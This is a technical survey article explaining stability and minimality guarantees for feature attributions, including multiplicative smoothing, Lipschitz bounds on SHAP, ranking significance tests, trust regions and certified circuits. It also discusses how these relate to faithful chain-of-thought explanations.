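# Stability and minimality guarantees for feature attributions, and their relation to faithful chain-of-thought explanations

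## What attributions, masks and guarantees are

A feature attribution explains a single prediction by a machine-learning model. It scores each part of the input, such as a word in a review or a patch of an X-ray image, by how much that part mattered to the prediction. People use attributions because they cannot tell why a large neural network made a prediction by looking at its millions of parameters, and because the same method works on nearly any model. Very little follows from a score on its own, so researchers have tried to prove things about attributions, chiefly that an explanation is stable (showing the model more of the input does not change the prediction) and minimal (the explanation contains no unnecessary features). Some have since looked for similar guarantees for the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before they answer.

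### Scores and selected subsets

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x with n features and returns one score per class; the model predicts the class with the highest score. Whoever wants the explanation decides what counts as a feature. A 224 × 224 colour image holds 150,528 numbers, too many to explain one by one, so *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) cuts such images into 64 patches and treats each patch as one feature. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses 196 smaller patches for images, and for text it treats each token, a word or a piece of a word, as a feature.

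Four ways of computing the scores recur in this literature. Gradient saliency, as defined in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), scores each pixel by the size of the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), runs the model on many randomly perturbed copies of the input, fits a simple linear model to the outputs, and uses the linear model's weights as the scores. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), scores each feature by how much the output changes when that feature is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed. Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), adds up the gradient along the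 straight line from an uninformative reference input to the actual one.

These methods can disagree even on simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and reference input (0, 0). Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the reference to the input. The averaging behind SHAP splits the credit equally. Both sets of scores add up to the model's output, as both methods require, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either. It is hard to see what evidence would settle which is better, but one can test how the model behaves when it is given only the features selected by their scores.

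Work on stability therefore mostly discards the size of the scores and keeps their ranking. The k highest-scoring features (often the top quarter) form the selected subset, which is treated as the explanation. A mask α records this choice as a row of n zeros and ones, with a 1 for each selected feature. Multiplying x by α position by position, written x ⊙ α, leaves the selected features unchanged and sets the others to zero.

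Here zero is the baseline value, which replaces a removed feature. Some replacement is needed because most models accept only complete inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues trace the need for a baseline to the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. But there is more than one way to represent a missing feature. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues grey out the removed regions. Any statement about a masked input is therefore relative to a baseline value. Masking can also produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on. A photograph with three quarters of its area blacked out may be such an input, in which case the prediction partly reflects the blacking-out itself.

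A selected subset should at least be consistent, meaning that f(x ⊙ α) and f(x) give the same class. The model then predicts the same class from the subset alone as from the whole input. (Lundberg and Lee use the same word for an unrelated axiom about how scores should change when the model changes.) Consistency is a weak requirement. In the opening example of Xue and colleagues, a Vision Transformer, a widely used type of image classifier, predicts "goldfish" for a photograph and does so again from the top quarter of the patches by SHAP score. When one more patch is revealed, it predicts "axolotl". On the DebugML blog, where they explain the method to a wider audience, Xue and colleagues argue that revealing more of an image should strengthen the evidence for the predicted class, so such a flip suggests that the selection contains too few of the important features. This intuition is debatable,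 since an extra feature may be real evidence for another class.

### An example with four features

Take four features a, b, c and d, each either 0 or 1, and the rule

h = a AND b AND NOT (c AND NOT d).

One may think of an alarm. It sounds when a and b are both on, c is a veto, and d cancels the veto. Let the input be all ones and the baseline value zero. On the full input h is 1. Four masks keep both a and b:

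| Features kept | Mask (a, b, c, d) | c AND NOT d | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a, b, c | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a, b, d | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a, b, c, d | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The subset {a, b} is consistent because h is 1 when only a and b are present. Adding c changes the prediction to 0, because c acts as a veto and d, the feature that cancels it, is absent. Adding both c and d restores the prediction to 1. A prediction can therefore stay the same under a large addition but change under a smaller one, so testing only the largest addition cannot establish stability. The prediction for {a, b, d} stays at 1 under every possible addition, because c is the only feature left to add and d cancels its veto.

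The SHAP scores for this input follow from writing h as the polynomial ab − abc + abcd. Averaging over orders shares each term's coefficient equally among the features in it, so a and b each get 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 = 5/12, c gets −1/3 + 1/4 = −1/12, and d gets 1/4 from the last term alone. The four scores sum to 1, the difference between h on the full input and h on the baseline. Integrated gradients, applied to the polynomial, gives the same scores. The ranking is sensible, but the top two features form the fragile subset {a, b}, the top three form the robust subset {a, b, d}, and the scores alone don't show where to cut.

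In real models, as in this example, whether a subset is consistent can depend on the values that stand in for removed features. If the stand-ins had been c = 1 and d = 0, {a, b} would not have been consistent, while {a, b, d} would have been consistent with either value of c. Whether a feature is superfluous also depends on the property one wants to keep. With the original stand-ins, dropping d from {a, b, d} preserves consistency but not stability, so a claim of minimality has to name the property.

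### Certificates

A person can check every addition when there are four features. But if there are 64 patches and the explanation selects 16, then 2^48 masks, or about 281 trillion, contain the selected subset. Nobody can run the model on all of them, so the claim that none changes the prediction needs a proof. A certificate is a proved statement about one explanation, for a specific model, input, selected subset and baseline value. Trying a thousand additions without seeing the prediction change is evidence of stability, but it becomes a certificate only when somebody states precisely what follows from those trials and proves it.

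Some certificates are certain, meaning that they hold without exception as long as their assumptions do. The table above amounts to one of these for {a, b, d}. Others are statistical, meaning that they rely on random samples and come with a stated confidence. A confidence of 95 per cent means that the sampling procedure would produce a false statement in at most 5 per cent of runs. It does not mean that the model fails 5 per cent of the time. A user with a single certificate cannot tell whether it came from a run that produced a false statement.

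A stability guarantee may apply to the original classifier or to a modified version of it. Xue and colleagues prove certificates of hard stability, the property that adding up to r features never changes the prediction. These certificates hold with certainty, but only for a smoothed model, which averages the original classifier's predictions over randomly masked copies of the input. Jin and colleagues instead test the original model on random additions, which yields statistical certificates for that model. Neither kind is always better. A hospital that deploys the smoothed model can be certain about the stability of its predictions, but that certainty doesn't carry over if the hospital keeps the original model.

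The smoothed model can behave very differently from the original. If smoothing keeps each of the alarm rule's four features with probability one half, all sixteen masks are equally likely. Since h is 1 on only three of them, the average is 3/16, and the smoothed rule predicts 0 on the full input, where h predicts 1. A certificate for the smoothed rule would therefore explain a prediction that h does not make on this input. This example exaggerates the difference, since large image classifiers tolerate missing patches far better than a rule that needs both a and b. Still, Jin and colleagues name lost accuracy as the main drawback of heavy smoothing.

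### Faithfulness, plausibility and chains of thought

Does an explanation with a certificate of stability also reflect how the model reached its prediction? The terms usually used to discuss this come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately represents the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the nicer-looking explanations, even though the highlights were unrelated to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore hold that people cannot test faithfulness by judging explanations,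 since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They worry most about a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

A certificate does not depend on how convincing anyone finds an explanation, so it is separate from plausibility. Its relation to faithfulness is less direct, because stability and consistency concern only which outputs go with which inputs. One could program the alarm rule to check c first or to check d first, and the two programs would agree on all sixteen inputs and so share every certificate. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it a virtue for an attribution to ignore such differences in implementation. But the two programs might still reason differently. Jacovi and Goldberg list among the field's working assumptions that identical predictions imply identical reasoning, and they leave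 open whether this is valid. They also list the assumption that features contribute independently of one another, which the alarm rule violates because c decides the outcome when d is absent and makes no difference when d is present.

They also doubt that any explanation will be completely faithful, since an explanation simplifies and therefore loses something. They ask instead for degrees of faithfulness, including some measure of confidence that the explanation of a particular decision is faithful. Certificates suit this request because each one is about a single explanation, but so far they certify only stability or minimality.

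A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that researchers introduced it mainly to improve performance on arithmetic and other multi-step problems; its use as an explanation was a by-product. The model first generates a text r from the input x, and then an answer from x and r together, but the answer need not depend on r. For example, a language model asked for the value of h on the all-ones input might write that d is 1, that d therefore cancels the veto, and that h is 1. This reasoning is valid, but the model might have answered 1 without it, perhaps because most such puzzles in its training data had that answer. In that case the text did not produce the answer. Or the answer may depend on the text, while the text omits something else that influenced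 what the model wrote. Whether the reasoning is valid, whether it produces the answer, and whether it reports what the model computed are therefore separate questions, and a proof about one does not settle the others.

### Where the guarantees come from

Work on provable explanations grew out of two earlier lines of work. One is formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves that a system meets a specification on every input in some stated range, often using logic solvers. Researchers apply it to explanations by looking for a sufficient subset, which is a set of features that, when held at their actual values, fix the prediction whatever values the other features take. In the alarm example, {a, b, d} is sufficient but {a, b} is not. These results are certain and apply to the original model. Researchers in this tradition, such as Shahaf Bassan and Guy Katz, are also the ones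 who have pursued minimality.

The other source is certified robustness, which grew out of attacks on image classifiers. It aims to prove that no input change smaller than a certain size can alter the prediction. Randomized smoothing, a standard tool for this, averages the model's output over random noise, and Xue and colleagues credit it as the inspiration for their method. Anton Xue's dissertation, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), spans both traditions, with a chapter on verifying neural networks and chapters on the two stability methods.

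The step from attributions to reasoning is most explicit in Eric Wong's talk *Explanations for Experts via Guarantees and Domain Knowledge*, given at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability. Wong observes that doctors and scientists have largely avoided machine-learning explanations, and he thinks this is because they do not know what to do with them. He proposes testing explanations against expert knowledge and certifying them so that each has one precise meaning, and he extends this programme from feature attributions to chains of thought. The extension is not automatic. For an image, a mask specifies which patches to hide or reveal. The steps of a chain of thought are written by the model rather than given in the input, and each may depend on earlier ones, so deleting one can leave the next without a premise. A guarantee for a chain of thought therefore requires a new decision about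 what may vary and what must stay the same.

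## Guarantees that the attribution itself does not change

A certificate of hard stability takes the explanation as fixed and concerns only the prediction. Researchers also use "stability" for properties that require the explanation to stay the same when the input, the model, the random numbers used to compute the scores, or something else varies. Much of the interest in these properties began with a discovery about saliency maps, which are attributions drawn as heat maps over an image.

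### Saliency maps that change while the prediction holds

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for imperceptible changes to an image that alter its saliency map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and computed maps with gradient saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes scores backwards through the network's layers. In one case they moved the highlighted region from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Even when they raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 at random, the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30 per cent on average. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

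The cause is the curvature of the class score. If the input moves by a small amount δ, the score's gradient changes by roughly Hδ, where H is the matrix of the score's second derivatives. For a linear model H is zero, so the map cannot change. In deep networks the score is highly curved, and there are so many input dimensions that tiny changes to each pixel add up. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that the direction that most changes the map can be at right angles to the one that most changes the prediction, which is why an attacker can change the map without changing the prediction.

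### Bounds on how far the scores can move

One response is to prove that a small change cannot move the scores far. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, did so for methods that remove features and measure the effect on the output, a family that includes SHAP and LIME. Their main assumption is that the model f is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that its outputs at two inputs never differ by more than L times the distance between the inputs. If removed features take baseline values, the SHAP scores φ then satisfy

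‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖,

where d is the number of features. The proof is short. Both inputs receive the same baseline values, so masking them never moves them further apart, and the output on any masked input changes by at most L‖x − x′‖. Each SHAP score is a weighted average of differences between two such outputs, so it changes by at most twice that amount. Combining d scores into one distance contributes the factor √d.

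The bound depends on how removed features are replaced. It is the same whether they are set to a baseline value or the model's output is averaged over values drawn from the data without regard to the remaining features. Drawing values that are typical given the remaining features produces more realistic inputs, but a change to the remaining features then also shifts the replacement values, and L grows to L + 2BM. B limits the size of the model's output, and M measures how quickly the distribution of the replacement values shifts. If the features are independent, M is zero. For two standardised Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.5, Lin and colleagues' formula gives M as about 0.6. With a correlation of 0.99, M is about 5, which adds about 10 to L for a classifier (B = 1). For some data no finite M exists, so the guarantee does not apply.

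When the model changes, the ranking of the removal methods reverses. Lin and colleagues show that if f′ replaces f, the SHAP scores move by at most 2√d times the largest difference between the two models' outputs. With baseline values, that maximum is taken over all possible inputs, including unrealistic masked ones, whereas with realistic stand-ins it is taken only over inputs that could occur in the data. Baseline values therefore leave room for fraud. A lender could train a model that agrees with a harmless one on all realistic applications and differs only on the masked ones that the attribution method uses. Earlier researchers had already hidden a model's reliance on sensitive features from LIME and SHAP. Realistic stand-ins prevent this if they are computed accurately, which is difficult.

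These bounds are loose, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. With 196 features the factor 2√d is 28, so if L is 1 and two inputs lie 0.01 apart, the bound allows the scores to move by 0.28, which is large given that SHAP scores for a class probability sum to at most 1. Determining L for a realistic network also takes a lot of computation. And even when the scores are bounded, their ranking can change, because two features with nearly equal scores can swap places after a tiny change. The more useful lesson is probably that stable attributions require a smooth model. When Lin and colleagues trained networks with a stronger penalty on large weights, which tends to lower L, the SHAP scores moved less under the same input changes.

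### Ranks that survive resampling

Scores can also differ between two runs on the same model and input. Exact SHAP scores require the model's output on every subset of features, so software usually estimates them from a random sample. LIME also uses random sampling. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast-cancer dataset, and LIME picked five features each time, but only three of them consistently.

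Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether a ranking would stay the same with unlimited sampling. The top feature may have come first partly by luck, which an ordinary significance test between the top two estimates doesn't account for, so they calculate how surprising its lead would be given that it came first. If this test succeeds, they move on to the second feature, then the third, and stop at the first failure. All the ranks verified by then are correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α is an error rate the user chooses. A second procedure checks only which features belong in the top K, regardless of order.

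The alarm rule shows why the two procedures differ. No amount of sampling can establish an order between a and b, because their SHAP scores tie at 5/12, but separating them from d, which scores 1/4, is easy. Goldwasser and Hooker estimate the required number of samples per feature as (z/gap)² times the sum of the two features' variances, where the gap is the difference between the two scores and z is 1.96 for a 5 per cent error rate. For a and d, the gap is 1/6 and the variances are about 0.24 and 0.19, so each feature needs roughly 60 samples. Halving the gap would quadruple that number.

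The proof assumes that the estimates are unbiased, normally distributed and independent, with known variances. Large samples make most of this approximately true. Independence fails for KernelSHAP, an efficient estimator that reuses the same samples for every feature, but its error rate still never exceeded α in tests on five tabular datasets. Sampling until the test happens to succeed also inflates the error rate. Goldwasser and Hooker offer one algorithm whose test remains valid whenever the user stops, and another that discards the samples for any two features it failed to separate and draws new ones. The first is so conservative that it rarely verified the order of the top five features within its budget.

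On a German credit dataset, with α at 0.05, they could not verify even the most important feature for more than a quarter of the inputs, which is a reason for caution when reading SHAP charts. Other methods may do worse. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) compares rankings for several kinds of model and finds SHAP's generally more reliable than LIME's. Even a verified ranking only shows that the features are correctly ordered by SHAP score. In the alarm example, the verified top two would be the fragile subset {a, b}.

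### Regions in which one explanation remains accurate

In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) fix an explanation and look for the inputs to which it still applies. Suppose LIME has explained a prediction at x₀ with a linear formula e. At a neighbouring input x, the formula's fidelity is 1 − |g(x) − e(x)|, where g(x) is the model's output. The trust region is the largest cube around x₀ in which fidelity stays at or above a threshold such as 0.75.

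The algorithm from Dhurandhar and colleagues samples inputs from a cube and queries the model on each to check the explanation's fidelity. If every sample passes, it tries a larger cube; if one fails, it tries a smaller one. After a set number of rounds, it returns the largest cube that passed. That cube may still contain inputs with too low a fidelity that the samples missed. If such inputs fill a fraction p of the cube, Q uniform samples all miss them with probability at most e^(−pQ). With 1,000 samples, that probability is less than 1 in 20,000 when p is 1 per cent, but about 90 per cent when p is 0.01 per cent. Dhurandhar and colleagues make a miss less likely by sampling more densely where fidelity already looks low. But p is not known in advance, so they estimate it from the same samples, and the confidence attached to a region is also an estimate.

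Knowing the model's Lipschitz constant L would make the certificate certain. If the formula has weights w and matches the model exactly at x₀, its error is at most t for every input within a distance of t/(‖w‖ + L) from x₀. For t = 0.25 and ‖w‖ = L = 1, that distance is 0.125. This guarantee requires no model queries and applies to the original model without smoothing.

LIME's regions were typically much wider than SHAP's in the experiments, but that doesn't make LIME better. There seems to be a trade-off between the width of the region and accuracy at the point being explained. SHAP typically matches the model exactly at that point, whereas LIME's formula had a fidelity of only 0.87 there for one applicant in a dataset of home-equity loans. For another applicant, LIME's fidelity at that point was below 0.75, and it had no region at all.

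A trust region also does not guarantee that a new explanation would look the same. Dhurandhar and colleagues recomputed LIME explanations for other applicants and found that the top five features overlapped with the original five by 85 per cent inside the region and by 77 per cent outside it. The difference is modest, and LIME's sampling noise may account for some of the mismatch inside the region.

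### Circuits that survive edits to the dataset

Some explanations select parts of the network instead of parts of the input. A circuit is a set of internal components, such as neurons or the connections between them, that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. To find a circuit for the concept "African crocodile", they might collect crocodile photographs, score each neuron on them and keep the highest-scoring fraction. Swapping a few photographs for equally good ones can produce a different circuit, so the circuit may reflect the photographs more than the concept.

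*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of randomized smoothing to the dataset. It runs the discovery method on 1,000 random subsamples, dropping each example with probability p, and counts how often each component is selected. A component enters the circuit if the share of runs that select it exceeds a threshold τ with sufficient statistical confidence, and stays out if the share that reject it does. Otherwise the procedure abstains, which also keeps the component out.

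Each run drops a given example with probability p, and editing that example has no effect on the runs that drop it. One edit can therefore change a component's share by at most 1 − p, and r edits can change it by at most 1 − p^r. A share above τ remains a majority as long as τ − (1 − p^r) is at least one half, so the certificate covers up to log(1.5 − τ)/log p edits, rounded down. For images, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which covers a single insertion, deletion or substitution.

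Their theorem is stronger than this argument supports. According to the theorem, a component in the circuit stays in it after up to r edits, but the proof establishes only that a majority of runs still select the component. With the image settings, one edit could lower the share of runs selecting it from just over 95 per cent to just over 55 per cent. That is still a majority, but it is below the threshold, so the method would abstain and the component would leave the circuit. They have proved only that no component switches between certified in and certified out.

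The experiments are hard to interpret. On ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, certified circuits kept 34 per cent of the neurons and classified 95 per cent of images correctly, while ordinary circuits kept 70 per cent and classified 83 per cent correctly. Anani and colleagues attribute the gain to the removal of spurious components; for "digital watch", the neurons on which the method abstained mostly responded to hands and wrists. But they test each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit biased towards answering "crocodile" would score well on crocodiles. And on a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the circuits reached 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 7 per cent for the full network. The circuits may have isolated the concepts, but they do not explain the network's predictions on the photographs it gets wrong.

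### When an explanation ought to change

It is not obvious that an explanation should stay the same when the input changes. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that, in their own attack, gradient saliency correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images, and the maps differ because that sensitivity differs. The alarm rule also shows this. If c is switched off, the alarm still sounds, but there is no longer a veto for d to cancel. The SHAP scores change to 1/2 for a and b and zero for c and d, so an attribution that stayed the same would be wrong. Lin and colleagues also note that a method that gives every feature a score of zero is perfectly robust but meaningless.

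The objection does not apply to the tests of Goldwasser and Hooker, which hold the model and the input fixed and remove only variation unrelated to the model's reasons. The Lipschitz bounds are compatible with the objection because they let scores change faster when the model changes faster. However, they only limit how much the scores change and cannot show that the changes reflect the model's reasons. Lin and colleagues offer some evidence on that point. When they progressively replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, removal-based scores changed more quickly than integrated gradients did, which is desirable when the learned behaviour is being destroyed.

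The certificates in Certified Circuits are more likely to cover changes that should alter the circuit. For language tasks, Anani and colleagues drop up to 99 per cent of the examples, which yields certificates for as many as 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. Someone could replace 59 of those prompts with prompts for an unrelated task and the certificate would still apply, although the circuit surely ought to be different. The image certificates avoid this problem only because they cover a single edit.

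Trust regions come closest to meeting the objection, because the region extends only as far as the explanation matches the model's output. But this guarantee covers only outputs. For example, the formula "always 1" is perfectly accurate for the alarm whether c is on or off, even though d matters in only one of those cases.

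## Certifying stability by averaging over random masks

The Lipschitz bounds on SHAP scores assume a smooth model, and most deep networks are not smooth enough for those bounds to be useful. Xue and colleagues therefore replace the model with one that is smooth by construction. Their method, multiplicative smoothing, limits how much the output can change when one feature is hidden or revealed. They use that limit to derive stability certificates for any selected subset of features, whichever attribution method produced it.

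### Full, hard and decremental stability

A selected subset is fully stable if adding any combination of the remaining features leaves the prediction unchanged. If the subset contains k of n features, each of the remaining n − k can be hidden or visible, so there are 2^(n−k) masks to check. In the goldfish photograph, 48 of the 64 patches are unselected, so there are 2^48 masks.

Full stability is also a demanding requirement for a model. Xue notes that it suits tasks such as credit scoring and medical prognosis, where a risk score should only rise as more risk factors are found. Image classifiers have no such structure. Selecting every feature trivially achieves full stability but explains nothing.

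Xue and colleagues therefore certify two weaker properties, both of which require the prediction to match the one from the selected subset alone. Hard stability with radius r, which their 2023 paper calls incremental stability, requires this when up to r features are added to the selected subset. Decremental stability with radius r requires it when up to r unselected features are hidden from the whole input. If both radii are at least half of n − k, the two properties together cover every possible addition, which amounts to full stability. For the goldfish photograph, both radii would need to be 24 patches, far more than the method can certify.

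In the alarm example, {a, b} has a radius of 0 for both properties, because adding c to it and hiding d from the full input both give {a, b, c}, where the alarm is silent.

### The smoothed model

Let f be the original classifier, with class scores between 0 and 1. The smoothed model draws random masks that keep each feature with probability λ, applies each mask to the input, runs f on the results and averages the scores. If an explanation has already masked the input, the random masks come on top, so f sees a feature only if both masks keep it. In symbols, the smoothed score for an explanation mask α is

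g(α) = average over random masks s of f(x ⊙ α ⊙ s).

With λ = 1, nothing is dropped and g equals f. Smaller values of λ mean heavier smoothing, and with λ = 0, g gives the same output for every input.

To see why g is smooth, take two explanation masks that differ only in whether they include feature i, and apply the same random mask s to both. With probability 1 − λ, s drops feature i, so the inputs to f are identical and so are its outputs. With probability λ, s keeps feature i, and each class score can differ by at most 1 because scores lie between 0 and 1. On average, each class score therefore differs by at most λ.

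If the two masks differ in r features, the outputs can differ only when s keeps at least one of those features. The probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities of keeping each one, which is rλ. Each class score therefore changes by at most rλ. The proof uses only the range of f's scores, so it applies to any network. It also does not require s to drop features independently, which matters later for the computation.

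### The certified radius and its ceiling

Let the gap be the difference between the highest and second-highest smoothed scores on the selected subset. Adding r features lowers the top score by at most rλ and raises any other score by at most rλ. The top class must stay on top as long as 2rλ is smaller than the gap, which gives

radius = gap / (2λ),

rounded down to a whole number of features. (When 2rλ exactly equals the gap, two classes could tie.) With λ = 1/4 and a gap of 0.9, the formula gives 1.8, so the certificate covers one added feature. Replacing the gap on the selected subset with the gap on the whole input gives the decremental radius.

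The goldfish photograph shows the kind of instability that smoothing prevents. According to Xue, the unsmoothed Vision Transformer gave "goldfish" a score of 96 per cent and "axolotl" 2 per cent on the selected patches. Adding one more patch reduced "goldfish" to 30 per cent and raised "axolotl" to 55 per cent. The prediction changed despite the large initial gap because nothing limited the effect of a single patch. In a model smoothed with λ = 1/4, one patch can change a score by at most 25 percentage points.

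Since the gap cannot exceed 1, the radius cannot exceed 1/(2λ). The method therefore certifies nothing when λ is above 1/2, and a larger radius requires heavier smoothing. The table shows the consequences for a 64-patch image and an explanation that selects 16 patches.

| λ | Patches f sees on average, whole image | Patches f sees on average, explanation only | Highest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
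| 1/2 | 32 | 8 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

To certify a radius of nearly 4 patches, f would have to predict the class with near certainty from an average of two patches out of 64. Large radii are therefore hard to certify even when they are within the upper limit.

The ceiling is a number of features, so the share of the input it covers depends on their size. Four patches make up about 6 per cent of an image divided into 64 patches, but only about 2 per cent of one divided into 196. Larger patches increase the share covered but make the explanation coarser.

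The bound also treats additions and removals alike, so the smoothness condition is stronger than stability requires, as Xue and colleagues acknowledge. If a subset has a certified radius of at least 1, dropping any one of its features leaves the smoothed prediction unchanged, so the subset is never minimal for consistency.

The decremental radius depends only on the gap for the whole input, so it is the same for a SHAP explanation, a LIME explanation and a random selection of patches. It guarantees that hiding a few features leaves the prediction for the whole input unchanged, but the user still has to check that the selected subset yields that prediction too. The decremental radius thus mostly describes the model and is less informative about the explanation than the hard-stability radius.

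### Why additive noise fails

Randomized smoothing usually adds noise, but adding noise to a mask would reveal hidden features. Suppose a hidden feature has the value 10 and a mask entry of 0, so the model should receive 0. If noise raises the entry to 0.3, the model receives 3, and the hidden value influences the output. Multiplicative smoothing avoids this because 0 multiplied by any random number is still 0.

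The leak matters because the proof varies the mask inside the average, whereas a user masks the input first and then runs the smoothed model. The certificate covers the user's procedure only if both procedures give the same output, which Xue and colleagues call masking equivalence. In the example, masking first turns the 10 into 0, and the noise then multiplies it by 1.3, so the model receives 0 instead of 3. Xue and colleagues prove that additive noise can violate masking equivalence, so a bound on the effect of changing the mask would not carry over to masked inputs.

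They also tried additive smoothing, which adds noise directly to the pixel values. It offers no stability guarantee but might still help in practice. On 250 images, they tested every way of adding a single patch to the explanation. The prediction stayed the same under all of these additions more often with multiplicative smoothing than with additive smoothing.

### An exact average from 64 masks

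If the random masks drop each of n features independently, there are 2^n possible masks, or about 18 billion billion for 64 patches. Averaging over a random sample of them would take less computation, but the result would be an estimate and the certificate only statistical. Both problems can be avoided because the proof requires only that each feature survive with probability λ, and allows any dependence between features.

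Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, had already used this freedom to certify image classifiers against small changes in pixel values. They compare each pixel with a random threshold and give the classifier only the interval the pixel falls into. Two similar images then produce the same input unless a threshold falls between their values at some pixel. Levine and Feizi derive all the thresholds from a single random number. Since image files store pixel values at a limited number of levels, the classifier can be run on every case. Earlier work on the same problem had used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a small chance of error.

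Xue and colleagues adapt the idea to masks. Their method works like a dial with q evenly spaced positions. Each feature has a fixed position, and a window covering a fraction λ of the dial moves round one position at a time. The window's q placements each define a mask that keeps the features inside the window. Every feature is therefore inside the window for exactly a fraction λ of the placements, as the proof requires. They mostly use q = 64, so 64 runs of f give the exact average. Larger values of q generally improved the smoothed model's performance but took proportionally more computation.

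The average is exact for these 64 masks, but it can differ from the average over all 2^64. The alarm rule with λ = 1/2 and the subset {a, b} is an example. If a and b share a position on the dial, the window always keeps or drops them together, and the smoothed score is 1/2. If they are on opposite sides, the window never contains both, and the score is 0. If they are dropped independently, the score is 1/4. The Lipschitz bound holds in all three cases, but the smoothed models differ. Xue and colleagues mention that an unlucky choice of positions is possible, but they did not encounter one in their experiments.

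Allowing dependence also makes the bound somewhat weaker. If features are dropped independently, the chance that at least one of r added features survives is 1 − (1 − λ)^r, which is less than the general bound of rλ when r is 2 or more. With λ = 1/8 and a gap of 0.9, this sharper bound would certify four additions, while the general formula certifies three. Certifying the fourth this way would take 2^64 runs of the model, which is hardly worth it for one more feature.

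### What smoothing does to the alarm

The alarm rule, which equals the polynomial ab − abc + abcd, shows what smoothing can cost. Jin and colleagues show that independent dropping multiplies each term by λ once for every feature in it, because the term counts only if all its features survive. The smoothed rule is therefore λ²ab − λ³abc + λ⁴abcd. With λ = 1/2, it gives these scores:

| Features visible | Original rule | Smoothed score for "alarm" | Smoothed prediction |
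|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| a, b, d | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| a, b, c, d | 1 | 3/16 | 0 |

The original rule sounds the alarm on {a, b}, but the smoothed rule scores "alarm" at 0.25 and "no alarm" at 0.75, so the prediction changes to "no alarm". The subset {a, b} is now consistent and fully stable, but only because the smoothed rule never sounds the alarm.

The certificate does not capture even this stability. The gap at {a, b} is 0.5, so the radius is 0.5 / (2 × 1/2) = 0.5, which rounds down to zero features. Heavier smoothing does produce a certificate, but it certifies the stability of "no alarm", the wrong prediction. With λ = 1/4, the score for "alarm" falls to 1/16, the gap grows to 7/8 and the radius is 1.75, which covers one added feature.

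No value of λ allows both a certificate and the prediction "alarm" from {a, b}. With independent dropping, the prediction requires λ² to exceed 1/2, so λ must be above 0.71, but a certificate requires λ to be at most 1/2. Placing a and b together on the dial does not help, since they survive at most a fraction λ of the time. The same problem affects any prediction that depends on a single indispensable feature. If the sentiment of a review depends on the word "not", smoothing with λ = 1/4 drops that word three times out of four. The method works best when the evidence for a class is spread over many features and a few of them suffice, as is often true of photographs.

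### Results on images and tweets

Xue and colleagues tested two image classifiers, Vision Transformer and the older ResNet50, and RoBERTa, a language model that they used to classify the sentiment of tweets. They first fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each value of λ, using inputs with randomly hidden features. This makes a model better at classifying incomplete inputs, but it also means that the certified model is an average over a retrained copy rather than over the original classifier.

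They computed certificates for 2,000 inputs from each dataset. When the explanation was the top quarter of patches by SHAP score, Vision Transformer's decremental radii were larger than its hard stability radii. This is expected because the decremental calculation starts from the whole image, which gives f four times as many patches and usually makes it more confident.

The radii were small. On the DebugML blog, Xue and colleagues report that with λ = 1/8, about 20 per cent of the images had a consistent explanation with a hard-stability radius of at least 1 per cent of the image, which they equate to roughly 1,500 pixel values. However, the masks hide or reveal whole patches, and one patch is 1.6 per cent of the image, so a radius of exactly 1 per cent would not cover adding a single patch. The share of images with a certificate for one added patch may therefore be below 20 per cent.

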